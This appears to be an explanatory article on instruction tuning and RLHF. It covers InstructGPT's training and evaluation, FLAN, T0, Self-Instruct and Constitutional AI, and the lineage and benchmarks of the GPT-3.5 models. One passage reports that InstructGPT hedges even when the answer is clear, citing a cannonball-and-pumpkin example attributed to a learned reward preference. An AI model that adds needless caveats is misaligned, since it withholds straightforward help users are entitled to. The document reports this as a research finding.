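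Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02. Suppose a 100-token response scores 1.2. If training has made each token 1.1 times as probable as it was, the penalty is $0.02 \times 100 \times \log 1.1$, or about 0.19, which leaves a reward of about 1.01. If each token has become 1.8 times as probable, the penalty is about 1.18, which leaves a reward of about 0.02. Labelers rated the results poorly both with no penalty and with $\beta$ at 2. The best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

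The last term is the pretraining objective again. $D_{\text{pretrain}}$ is text from GPT-3's original training data, and $\gamma$, set to 27.8, controls how much predicting that text counts in training. OpenAI added this term to reduce the damage that tuning did to performance on other tasks, and it made little difference to labelers' preferences. "InstructGPT" normally means the version trained with this term.

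OpenAI said in its announcement that it trained the versions it deployed to customers on the same human feedback as these models, but with a slightly different method.

### Did labelers prefer the result?

For the main evaluation, labelers compared responses to prompts from customers who had not contributed to the training data. The baseline was the 175-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning only, and each other model's score was the share of comparisons it won against it.

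The paper's best-known result, that labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, is based on these scores. The small tuned model did better against the common opponent than the large untuned one did. This comparison is somewhat indirect, but the result also held when GPT-3 was given a helpful prompt with worked examples.

Ouyang and colleagues compared the largest InstructGPT model with the largest GPT-3 model. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's response 85 ± 3 percent of the time, and 71 ± 4 percent of the time when GPT-3 had the helpful prompt. The drop suggests that good prompting could have achieved some of what tuning did. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for good prompts, and the team used the one that got GPT-3 the highest score from the reward model. A longer search might have found a better prompt and narrowed the gap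 further.

Supervised fine-tuning alone also beat the prompted GPT-3, and reinforcement learning improved the results further. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 tuned on FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks with instructions.

This comparison may have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written the test prompts for an instruction-following model and most of the judges had also supplied the training data. The researchers tested both concerns. On prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, the results were much the same, though InstructGPT did slightly worse at the larger sizes. Labelers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original group did. These checks make the result much more convincing, although the new labelers came from the same two suppliers.

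InstructGPT also followed some instructions that were rare in its tuning data. When asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote a story in French, while GPT-3 produced three more story assignments. Given the same request in Swedish, InstructGPT wrote the story mostly in English. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour and did not measure how often it occurred.

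### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

Some tasks, such as summarising an article, call for a response that uses only information in the prompt. On these tasks, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time and GPT-3 did so 41 percent of the time.

OpenAI's announcement gives a slightly lower figure for InstructGPT, 17 percent, compared with 8 percent for the models that had only supervised fine-tuning. The supervised models invented less, even though labelers liked them less. One possible reason is that the labelers' demonstrations were short, averaging 38 tokens on their own prompts and 88 on customers' prompts, and a short response has less room for inventions. Another is that the training labelers were putting helpfulness first.

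InstructGPT's response to the shopping-list prompt illustrates this. GPT-3 had only continued the recipe with a baking step. InstructGPT began with the same step but then wrote a list, which included eight zucchini and a pound of ground beef. A shopper may well want quantities, so this response looks more helpful than the labeler's list, which had none. But the recipe didn't say how much zucchini or beef to use, so InstructGPT had to make those quantities up.

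The evidence on general truthfulness is weaker. In the preprint, Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. In the NeurIPS conference version, they claimed only that it did so "more often", and they thanked two colleagues for pointing out that the automatic scoring overstated the gains. Human raters found small but significant improvements for the larger models. The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

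InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked for respectful language. The researchers gave the models openings of sentences, many of them rude, and measured the toxicity of the continuations with an automatic scorer. With an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased, the largest GPT-3 averaged 0.233 and the largest InstructGPT averaged 0.196. Without the instruction, they averaged 0.231 and 0.234. When the prompt asked for offensive language, InstructGPT produced much more toxic text than GPT-3. The lower toxicity therefore seems to come more from better instruction following than from a weaker tendency to write toxic text.

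To measure bias, the researchers used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether the mechanic who finished a repair is "he" or "she". They calculated how evenly each model divided its probability between the two sentences, using entropy, which is 1 for an even split and 0 for complete certainty. On the pairs about gender and occupation, the largest GPT-3 and the largest InstructGPT had almost the same average entropy, 0.735 and 0.737. Asking InstructGPT to be respectful lowered its entropy, which counts as more bias. This may partly be a flaw in the measure, since Ouyang and colleagues observe that the instructed models seemed more certain of their choices whether or not the choices were stereotypical.

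### Did tuning pay better than a model 100 times larger?

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that RLHF made models more helpful than a hundredfold increase in size did. They suggest that investing in the alignment of existing models was, at the time, more cost-effective than training larger ones. This can be checked against the amounts of computation used, which are measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a computer that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second for a day, or $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ operations.

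| Training run | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 3,640 | 100% |
| Pretraining GPT-3, 1.3 billion parameters | 27.5 | 0.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 175 billion parameters | 4.9 | 0.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, 175 billion parameters | 60 | 1.6% |

The figure for the small model comes from Brown and colleagues. According to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which lists the same two pretraining runs, the larger run took about 132 times as many operations as the smaller.

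 Both runs cover the same number of tokens in that paper's list, so the difference comes almost entirely from the number of parameters.

Ouyang and colleagues don't report how much computation it took to tune the 1.3-billion-parameter model. It must have been much less than for the largest one, but even if it was the same, pretraining and tuning the small model would have taken 27.5 + 4.9 + 60 = 92.4 petaflop/s-days, about a fortieth of what pretraining the large GPT-3 took. Since labelers preferred the small model's responses to the large GPT-3's, tuning increased their approval more per unit of computation than the extra size did.

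Whether it also cost less money is harder to check, because the table leaves out the reward model, the experimental runs and the labelers' wages. Ouyang and colleagues say that data collection and all the training runs cost a fraction of what OpenAI spent on GPT-3, which is easy to believe with about 40 contractors. But they confirm in the conference version's checklist that they did not disclose the total computation or what they paid the labelers.

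The study compared a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to an untuned one with 175 billion, but OpenAI was choosing between tuning the 175-billion-parameter model and training a larger one. OpenAI did not measure how much labelers would have liked an untuned model 100 times the size of GPT-3. The recommendation to tune is still sensible, because a developer who has already pretrained a model can tune it with about 2 percent more computation.

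The result also depends on what one counts as better. The small InstructGPT did much worse than the large GPT-3 on several standard tests when the prompt included no worked examples. It chose the right ending for a short description of everyday events 55 percent of the time, against 78 percent for GPT-3, and it scored 25.8 BLEU on translation from French to English, against 38.9. Labelers preferred the small model because it usually attempted the task in the prompt, and most of the customers' prompts asked for things like stories, advertisements and ideas. A customer who needed translations, and knew how to prompt for them, would have been better off with the large GPT-3. The preprint limits its claim about cost-effectiveness to "our customers' natural language task distribution". The conference version drops this qualification, which seems like a mistake.

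### Whose intent did InstructGPT learn?

The labelers who supplied the training signal could not see what a prompt was for or where the response would end up.

Nineteen of the labelers answered a voluntary survey. About three-quarters of them were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 percent each, followed by American at 17 percent. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this group does not represent everyone who will use the models or be affected by them. More than 96 percent of the data was in English.

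The labelers also disagreed with one another, with two of them giving the same judgement 72.6 ± 1.5 percent of the time. This is not a sign of careless work, since the researchers in an earlier OpenAI project on summaries agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. If every pair of responses split the labelers in the same proportion, agreement of about 73 percent would mean that roughly 84 percent of them preferred one response and 16 percent the other.

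The reward model correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by labelers who had supplied its training data, about the rate at which labelers agreed with each other. It also predicted 69.6 percent of the choices made by other labelers, so it had learned preferences that labelers in this pool broadly share.

However, the training method does not preserve disagreement among labelers. Suppose two-thirds of them prefer a bare shopping list and one-third prefer a list with quantities. The reward model gets the lowest loss by scoring the bare list 0.69 higher, because $\sigma(0.69)$ is about two-thirds. If the fine-tuned model produces each kind of list half of the time and reinforcement learning moves it to producing only bare lists, the average score rises by about 0.35 and the penalty by only $0.02 \times \log 2$, or 0.014. The objective strongly favours giving everyone the bare list,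 including the third who would rather have quantities.

OpenAI would have had trouble noticing disagreements between labelers in its data, because only one labeler judged most of the comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues suggest collecting several judgements of each comparison to find out where people disagree. They also point out that the average preference may be the wrong target. For example, it may be better to give more weight to labelers from a minority group when the text mainly affects that group.

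The researchers' own preferences also shaped the data. They chose labelers partly for agreeing with them, wrote the guidelines, and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. One likely effect is that InstructGPT sometimes hedges even when the answer is fairly clear. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, listed several factors that might matter, and only then mentioned that the pumpkin might break. The researchers had told labelers to reward responses that admit uncertainty, and they suspect that the reward model learned this preference and that InstructGPT learned to hedge from it.

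Customers' requests shaped the data. For most of the project, OpenAI chose these customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, so people in OpenAI's networks were overrepresented. OpenAI says its API rules also shaped the data by limiting what customers could use the API for.

Ouyang and colleagues present InstructGPT as a demonstration that the method can align a model with one particular group for one particular application, without claiming that any of the groups involved is the right source of preferences. They raise the option of training models that can adopt the preferences of different groups, so that each community could use a version it endorses. Someone would still have to decide which groups get a version, and each version would also affect people who don't use it.

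## How do the training data for the three goals differ?

Developers build capability mainly from raw text, instruction following from instructions paired with responses, and intent alignment from people's demonstrations and comparisons. A demonstration is also a request paired with a response, so it can look just like an instruction-following example. The two differ in where the request came from and who decided what counts as a good response.

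| | Raw text | Instruction-response pairs | Demonstrations and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual source | Web pages, books, code | Research datasets, or another model | Labelers responding to users' requests |
| Typical size | Hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens | Tens of thousands to millions of examples | Tens of thousands of prompts, for InstructGPT |
| Label | The next token | One reference answer | A response the labeler wrote, or a ranking |
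| What it can teach | Facts, languages, skills, styles | That a response should carry out the instruction | Which of several possible responses people want |

### The teacher's request in each kind of data

Take the teacher's request to shorten a letter about a school trip to under 60 words. These entries are imaginary, but the formats are real:

- **Raw text:** a web page of writing exercises. Exercise 1 is "Shorten this letter to under 60 words", then comes the letter, then exercise 2.
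- **Instruction-response pair:** the same instruction and letter, followed by a short version that was already in a dataset of summaries.
- **Demonstration:** the teacher's own request and letter, followed by a 57-word version that a labeler wrote after working out what parents need to know.
- **Comparison:** the teacher's request and letter with two responses. The labeler ranks the 57-word version above a 52-word version that leaves out the consent deadline.

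The model learns to predict the whole web page, including exercise 2. Developers usually train it on only the response in the pair, so it learns that a short letter should come next. But if the short letter in the dataset leaves out the deadline, tuning makes that omission more likely.

Unlike the instruction, the comparison indicates that the deadline matters. But a single comparison doesn't reveal the labeler's reason. The winning letter is also five words longer, so a reward model could just as well learn that longer letters are better. It needs many comparisons to distinguish these explanations.

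### Raw text

Nemotron-CC, an open collection of raw text, contains 7 trillion tokens, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). That is too much text to label by hand, but people do choose what goes into it. Most developers start from web pages that overlap with Common Crawl, which favours wikis, news sites and blogs and is heavily skewed towards English. They then filter out pages they consider poor.

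One popular filter discards pages that are assigned a low probability by small language models trained on Wikipedia. This favors text in Wikipedia's neutral, fairly formal style and tends to remove minority dialects. A developer's idea of good writing therefore affects the model long before any labeler sees it.

Raw text also contains some ready-made instruction data. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* that many websites list trivia questions with their answers, which is what a researcher would collect to train a model to answer questions. They suspect that such pages explain much of what base models can do without being shown examples. If so, instruction tuning trains the model on a higher concentration of a kind of data that was already in its pretraining text.

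### FLAN: old datasets with new instructions

In 2021, two groups tested whether a model fine-tuned to follow instructions on many tasks would also follow instructions for new kinds of tasks. Both used existing datasets that already included answers, so they only had to write the instructions.

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) sorted 62 public datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension. For each dataset they wrote ten templates, or instructions with gaps for the data. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review instead of asking whether a review was positive. When a task had a fixed set of answers, they listed the options in the prompt, because otherwise a model may spread its probability over many ways of saying "yes".

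They tuned LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters, and called the result FLAN. Tuning took less than 2 percent as many steps as pretraining.

Each version of FLAN was tested on a whole cluster of tasks that had been left out of its training. The version tested on translation, for example, was trained without any translation datasets. In the table below, FLAN's scores are averages over several templates, and the third column shows LaMDA-PT's scores when it was given five or ten examples.

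| Task, absent from FLAN's tuning | LaMDA-PT, no examples | LaMDA-PT, with examples | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English (BLEU) | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| Romanian to English (BLEU) | 9.7 | 37.5 | 36.8 |
| TriviaQA, factual questions (% correct) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| SST-2, positive or negative film reviews (% correct) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| ANLI R1, whether one text follows from another (% correct) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |

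In the first four rows, tuning on other tasks helped about as much as putting examples of the task in the prompt. LaMDA-PT could already translate from French, and after tuning it would do so when asked. In the last row, only tuning helped. The second column probably understates LaMDA-PT's ability, because Wei and colleagues tested it with prompts written for GPT-3 and did not adapt them.

FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given examples in the prompt. For this comparison, Wei and colleagues used the prompt template that had scored best on a separate set of labeled questions, where such a set was available, so a user who typed the first wording that came to mind would get slightly worse results.

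Instruction tuning did little for tasks that already consist of continuing a text. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the right ending to a description of everyday events, the score fell from 57.0 to 56.4 percent. FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three of seven such tasks. Wei and colleagues explain that an instruction is largely redundant when the task matches the pretraining objective.

The instructions contributed to FLAN's gains, beyond the practice on many tasks. Wei and colleagues tested this by tuning one model on bare inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation. It averaged 37.3 across four held-out clusters, while FLAN averaged 55.2. Another model, tuned with the task and dataset names in place of instructions, reached 47.0 at best.

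The benefit also depended on model size. Wei and colleagues tuned models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. The two largest improved on held-out tasks, but the three smallest got worse. Wei and colleagues guessed that learning the roughly 40 tuning tasks used up the small models' capacity, while the large ones had enough left to learn how to follow instructions in general. The other group's results don't fit this explanation very well.

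### T0: a smaller model and more varied instructions

Sanh and colleagues collected their templates through an open call, and 36 people from 24 institutions contributed. The collection grew to 2,073 templates for 177 datasets. Contributors could write in any style a fluent English speaker would understand. In one template for spotting duplicate questions, the user is a Quora administrator who wants to know whether to merge two posts.

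The resulting model, T0, has 11 billion parameters. Sanh and colleagues left four types of task out of its tuning: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, working out what a pronoun refers to, completing sentences, and telling apart the senses of a word. They left out the first because most people can do it without being taught.

Sanh and colleagues found that, with no examples in the prompt, T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets with about a sixteenth of the parameters. If anything, the comparison favored GPT-3, because T0's score was the median over all the templates for a dataset, while GPT-3's published score came from a single prompt. When Sanh and colleagues gave GPT-3 ten prompts for one dataset, its accuracy was close to chance on nine of them.

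On HellaSwag, one of the two exceptions, T0's median score rose from 33.65 to 57.93 percent when Sanh and colleagues removed the instructions from the prompts.

A T0 model with only 3 billion parameters also improved on held-out tasks, although FLAN's method had made an 8-billion-parameter model worse. Sanh and colleagues suggest that their model improved because its base model had first learned to fill in missing stretches of text, which may be better preparation than next-token prediction alone, and because their templates were more varied. They did not test these explanations separately. Since this small T0 model improved and labelers liked the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, instruction tuning probably does not need a very large model. The smaller FLAN models probably failed because of something about those models or their data.

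### One base model, three sets of tuning data

FLAN and T0 started from different base models, so we can't judge from their scores whether their data were better or worse than OpenAI's. Ouyang and colleagues compared the data more directly by tuning the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 separately on about a million examples from each dataset. For each dataset, they kept the version of the model that scored best on their reward model.

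Labelers preferred InstructGPT's responses to the FLAN version's 78 ± 4 percent of the time and to the T0 version's 79 ± 4 percent. Both versions did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with a good prompt.

InstructGPT had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so those two figures reflect a difference in method as well as in data. The version of GPT-3 with only supervised fine-tuning is a fairer baseline because, like the others, it learned from written responses. The FLAN version won 29.8 percent of comparisons against it, and the T0 version won 26.8 percent. Training on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts worked better than training on a million examples made from templates, which suggests that the content of the data mattered much more than the amount.

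Ouyang and colleagues give two explanations. One is that researchers tend to build datasets around tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering. OpenAI's customers mostly wanted other things, as labelers found when they sorted the prompts used for the reward model:

| Use | Share of customers' prompts |
|---|---|
| Generating text, such as stories | 45.6% |
| Answering open questions | 12.4% |
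| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarising | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Other | 3.5% |
| Answering questions from a given text | 2.6% |
| Extracting information | 1.9% |

Generation and brainstorming make up about 57 percent of these prompts, while classification and question answering make up about 18 percent. Training a model to choose between "positive" and "negative" does little to prepare it for writing a story about a bear at the beach.

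Their other explanation is that public datasets rarely contain a wide variety of inputs, at least of the kinds that real users would type.

However, the test favoured InstructGPT because the test prompts came from the same source as InstructGPT's training prompts. The labelers also judged overall preference, so their choices can't show how often the FLAN version failed to follow the instruction and how often it followed the instruction but missed what the user wanted.

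Which of two models does better can depend on how closely the test resembles each one's training data. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) compared text-davinci-001, a version of InstructGPT that OpenAI had tuned on demonstrations, with a GPT-3 that they tuned on a public collection of language tasks. On unseen tasks from the same collection, their GPT-3 scored 49.5 and text-davinci-001 scored 40.8. On 252 new instructions for practical uses such as writing emails, which were more like text-davinci-001's training data, text-davinci-001 did much better.

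The 78 and 79 percent results are therefore good evidence of what OpenAI's customers would have liked, but weaker evidence of instruction following in general. Ouyang and colleagues say that the broadest instruction-following model would learn from both types of data.

### Instructions written by a model

Writing varied instructions by hand is slow, and people tend to come up with the same familiar tasks. Wang and colleagues had GPT-3 write them instead. They started with 175 tasks of their own and repeated these steps:

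1. They put eight instructions in a prompt, six written by people and two by the model, and GPT-3 continued the list.
2. They prompted GPT-3 to decide whether each new instruction was a classification task.
3. GPT-3 wrote an input and an answer for each instruction. For classification tasks it wrote the answer first, because otherwise the inputs were lopsided. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for example, it usually wrote sentences without any.
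4. A program removed instructions that were too similar to existing ones, or that mentioned things like images, and added the rest to the pool.

The first step uses the behaviour that made GPT-3 such a poor assistant. When asked to explain the moon landing, GPT-3 had produced more requests, and the researchers used this behaviour to generate the requests they needed.

The process yielded 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 instructions and found that 92 percent described a valid task, but only 58 percent of the answers were correct and acceptable. Tuning GPT-3 on this data nevertheless raised its score on the public collection from 6.8 to 39.9, close to text-davinci-001's 40.8. The score measures overlap with a reference answer. Untuned GPT-3 tended to ramble without stopping, so some of the gain probably came from learning to answer once and then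 stop.

On the 252 practical instructions, the share of acceptable responses was 5 percentage points below that of text-davinci-001. The researchers who wrote these instructions also rated the responses, which makes this result a little less reliable. Adding data beyond about 16,000 instructions hardly helped, but performance rose by 10 percent when Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-3's answers with better ones from text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model.

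Stanford trained its Alpaca model on requests generated by Self-Instruct and answers from text-davinci-003, according to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023). OpenAI had already tuned text-davinci-003 for its users, so anyone who trains on a dataset like Alpaca's probably picks up some of OpenAI's choices about what a good answer is, even if they use only instruction data and collect no human preferences.

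An instruction dataset can also pair human writing with generated instructions. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model read web documents and write instructions that each document could answer, then select the best pairs for further tuning. After two rounds, their version of Meta's LLaMA model beat all other LLaMA-based models on a public leaderboard, excluding those that had learned from a stronger model's answers. A web page used as raw text in pretraining can therefore also serve as a response in instruction tuning.

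Model-written instructions are now common. Ziems and colleagues describe growing use of synthetic data and say that few organisations have people write all their instruction data from scratch. The software company Databricks did so for its dataset Dolly-15k. Ziems and colleagues see ethical and scientific benefits in this approach when contributors consent and are credited and paid, but it takes a lot of work.

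### Preferences from models and written principles

*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes a preference dataset as a set of prompts, each with several candidate responses and an evaluator's judgments of them. Developers also produce much of the preference data automatically.

Each part limits what a model can learn from the data. If every candidate letter leaves out the consent deadline, the model can't learn from a ranking of them that parents need it. Candidates from a stronger model may include the deadline, but they can also be responses that the model in training would rarely produce, which makes the comparison less useful. Some developers therefore sample from the current model throughout training, which takes more computation.

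The evaluator is now often another language model. Song attributes this change to lower cost and more consistent judgments, and adds that people often disagree about complex reasoning and code. However, model judges tend to favour longer responses, responses from their own family of models, and whichever response comes first. Developers can correct for some of these biases by adjusting for length, using a judge from another family, and swapping the order of the responses. Otherwise, the tuned model learns the judge's biases along with the intended preferences.

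A model judge also needs a standard. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, the developer writes principles in ordinary language, and a model uses them to critique and revise responses and to produce preference labels. A few pages of principles can replace thousands of human comparisons. Written principles are also easier to inspect than a pattern implicit in many rankings. However, the model still has to interpret them, and two sensible principles can conflict.

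Written principles also change who makes the decisions. Ziems and colleagues observe that methods like this one move important choices from data contributors to the model acting as judge and the central authorities behind it. InstructGPT's labelers could still apply their own sense of what a user wanted.

Some projects have instead asked more people. OpenAssistant Conversations contains data from more than 13,000 volunteers in 35 languages, but 89 percent of its annotators identified as male and their median age was 26. For its Community Alignment Dataset, Meta recruited 15,000 participants from five countries through a survey company. Recruiting participants deliberately can correct some of the imbalance, though Ziems and colleagues note that survey companies don't reach people everywhere.

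More examples or more judges won't necessarily help if the developer has misunderstood what users want. Ziems and colleagues describe the design of GPTCoach, a chatbot that encourages people to exercise. Its designers interviewed health experts and learned that good coaches avoid unsolicited advice and help clients identify their own goals. The designers then got this behaviour from an existing model with a sequence of prompts, without collecting new training data. The obvious approach would have been to collect data about users and train a model to give personalised advice. If labelers had ranked pieces of advice, the model would have learned to give better advice, but the experts thought it should mostly ask questions.

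## What was GPT-3.5, and what did tuning contribute to it?

GPT-3.5 is OpenAI's name for a series of language models that it released between GPT-3 and GPT-4. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched at the end of November 2022, was based on a model from this series. The models differed from GPT-3 in both pretraining and tuning, so either change could explain why someone found them more useful than GPT-3.

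OpenAI did not publish a paper on GPT-3.5, so researchers who wanted to know how it had trained the models had to rely mainly on a short web page, *Model index for researchers*. OpenAI later took the page down, but its content survives in copies and quotations. Within two weeks of ChatGPT's launch, Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) published an attempt to trace the new models' abilities to their sources, partly to help others reproduce GPT-3.5.

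### The models behind the name

In the index, OpenAI described GPT-3.5 as a series trained on "a blend of text and code from before Q4 2021", a description preserved in the web note *GPT-3.5*. OpenAI built the series' tuned models on the base model, code-davinci-002. This model was easy to overlook as a general language model because OpenAI recommended it for completing code.

| Model | Series | Built on | Tuning |
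|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | GPT-3 | – | None |
| davinci-instruct-beta | GPT-3 | davinci | Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | davinci | FeedME (demonstrations and top-rated model outputs) |
| code-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | – | None |
| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | "Improvement on" text-davinci-002 | Reinforcement learning with a reward model |
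| gpt-3.5-turbo | GPT-3.5 | "Improvement on" text-davinci-003 | Optimised for chat, method not given |

"Improvement on" could mean either that OpenAI continued training from the previous model's parameters or that it went back to the base model and tuned it again.

The names are also misleading. Text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 have different base models, although they look like two versions of one model. OpenAI had not announced GPT-3.5 before ChatGPT came out, and AIwire's *OpenAI's New GPT-3.5 Chatbot Can Rhyme like Snoop Dogg* assigned text-davinci-002 to GPT-3 even though it explained the new series. Davinci-002, the base model that OpenAI later released to replace davinci and the smaller curie, is different from both code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002.

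### Tuning on responses rated 7 out of 7

FeedME is short for "feedback made easy". Labelers scored the overall quality of responses from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI kept the ones that scored 7 out of 7. It then fine-tuned the new model on these responses and on demonstrations written by people.

Suppose labelers rate four shortened versions of the teacher's letter, and the scores are 7, 7, 5 and 2. FeedME trains the model to predict the two letters that scored 7 and discards the others, so the model gets no direct information about what was wrong with the letter that scored 2. The reinforcement learning used for text-davinci-003 also uses the low scores. It scores the model's own responses, so it can correct mistakes that this particular model makes.

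According to the index, OpenAI took the best responses from all of its models, so text-davinci-002 may have learned from the responses of another model trained with RLHF. OpenAI did not say which models the responses came from. FeedME uses human ratings, as RLHF does, but trains the model with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Some researchers would call this a simple form of reinforcement learning, which makes statements about whether a model "had RLHF" harder to interpret.

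### How outsiders mistook one method for the other

OpenAI used the name InstructGPT for both the models in its paper and the models it sold through its API. It noted that it had trained the API models slightly differently, but many readers missed this or did not realise what it meant.

OpenAI's index listed davinci-instruct-beta as the closest match to the paper's largest supervised model, but it listed no close match for the three InstructGPT models trained with reinforcement learning. We therefore can't tell directly from the paper's results how labelers would have rated text-davinci-001.

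Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) shows how the mistake affected research. Mode collapse here means that a model puts most of its probability on a few outputs where a base model would spread it more widely. The post described this behaviour in text-davinci-002 and originally had "due to RLHF" in its title. The author then learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on the model, removed those words, and told readers to substitute "mystery method" for RLHF throughout the post. The author could not remember exactly how the assumption had become unquestioned. A separate correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, pointed out that text-davinci-001 had not gone through RLHF as the paper described it either.

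This changed what the observations were evidence for. If text-davinci-002 was unusually confident, supervised fine-tuning on selected responses might be enough to cause mode collapse. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports early experiments in which mode collapse was more common in text-davinci-002 than in models tuned with RLHF, whose outputs were in some cases even more varied than those of base models.

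Another problem with the original comparison is that it set text-davinci-002 against davinci, which is not its base model, so some of the difference could have come from pretraining. Isolating the effect of tuning would require comparing text-davinci-002 with code-davinci-002.

### What changed with the new base model

*GPT-Fathom* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's older and newer models on more than 20 benchmarks, using the same prompts for every model on a given benchmark. Except on the coding test, the scores below come from prompts with one to eight worked examples. For BBH and GSM8K, the examples also showed step-by-step reasoning, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting.

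| Benchmark | davinci | text-davinci-001 | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo (March 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 34.3 | 46.7 | 69.1 | 62.1 | 63.7 | 66.6 |
| BBH, difficult reasoning tasks | 39.1 | 38.6 | 71.6 | 66.0 | 69.0 | 63.8 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 12.1 | 15.6 | 60.2 | 47.3 | 59.4 | 78.2 |
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 61.5 | 68.0 | 82.6 | 78.6 | 82.5 | 83.2 |
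| DROP, reading comprehension | 2.5 | 33.1 | 10.7 | 47.7 | 56.4 | 39.1 |
| HumanEval, Python problems | 0.0 | 0.6 | 24.2 | 29.3 | 57.6 | 53.9 |

Code-davinci-002 scored about 35 points higher than davinci on MMLU and 48 points higher on GSM8K. Neither model was tuned, so the difference comes from pretraining.

OpenAI tuned both text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 with FeedME, but text-davinci-002 scored 15 points higher on MMLU and 32 points higher on GSM8K. This fits well with the comparison of the untuned models, though it is weaker evidence of the base model's effect because the tuning data may also have differed. Most of the capability that users gained by switching to text-davinci-002 probably came from its new base model.

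Zheng and colleagues suggest that adding code to pretraining could raise a model's overall potential, especially its reasoning. Their results are consistent with this but don't separate the effect of code from that of other changes. OpenAI may also have used more text, newer text, better filtering or more computation. To isolate the effect of code, OpenAI would have had to train two base models that differed only in whether their training data included code.

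### What tuning did to the same base

Tuning did not raise most of these scores. In Zheng and colleagues' full table, code-davinci-002 did better than text-davinci-002 on 17 of 24 measures, tied on one and did worse on six. It did better than text-davinci-003 on 13 and worse on 11.

Zheng and colleagues describe text-davinci-003 as comparable to the base model or slightly worse on most benchmarks except coding. This seems a little harsh, because several of the base model's 13 wins were tiny, such as 82.6 against 82.5 on TriviaQA, while text-davinci-003 gained 9 points on Natural Questions, another test of factual knowledge, and 12 on WebQuestions. Its toxicity score was also lower, at 9.6 against 15.0. But the broader point holds for academic benchmarks, where the move from davinci to code-davinci-002 made much more difference than any of the later tuning, up to text-davinci-003.

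Tuning may also have raised some scores by improving how the model presents its answers. Zheng and colleagues had each model write freely and used a program to find the answer in its text, so a model could lose points for a correct answer in the wrong form. On DROP, code-davinci-002 scored 10.7 and text-davinci-002 scored 47.7. LLaMA-65B and Llama 2-70B, two base models from Meta, also scored only 10.0 and 12.1, although they did well on other reading tests. All three base models probably had trouble giving a short answer and stopping. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their program could miss correct answers, especially from models that follow instructions poorly.

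The number of worked examples in the prompt also affects which model appears better. On HellaSwag, where models choose the ending to a passage, text-davinci-002 scored 53.3 percent with no examples, compared with 39.2 percent for code-davinci-002. With ten examples, code-davinci-002 scored higher, with 73.4 percent to 66.4 percent.

### Comparing the series with and without examples

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, studied this effect more systematically. They tested six models on 21 datasets covering nine kinds of language task, using three prompts per dataset and giving the models zero, one or three examples. These are some of their average scores:

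| Task | Examples | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech (WSJ) | 0 | 46.5 | 71.0 | 75.0 | Wrong format |
| | 3 | 85.7 | 79.5 | 83.7 | 77.2 |
| Spotting duplicate questions (QQP) | 0 | 37.7 | 63.0 | 81.0 | 79.2 |
| | 3 | 79.0 | 80.3 | 83.0 | 80.7 |
| Spotting paraphrases (MRPC) | 0 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 70.2 | 73.6 |
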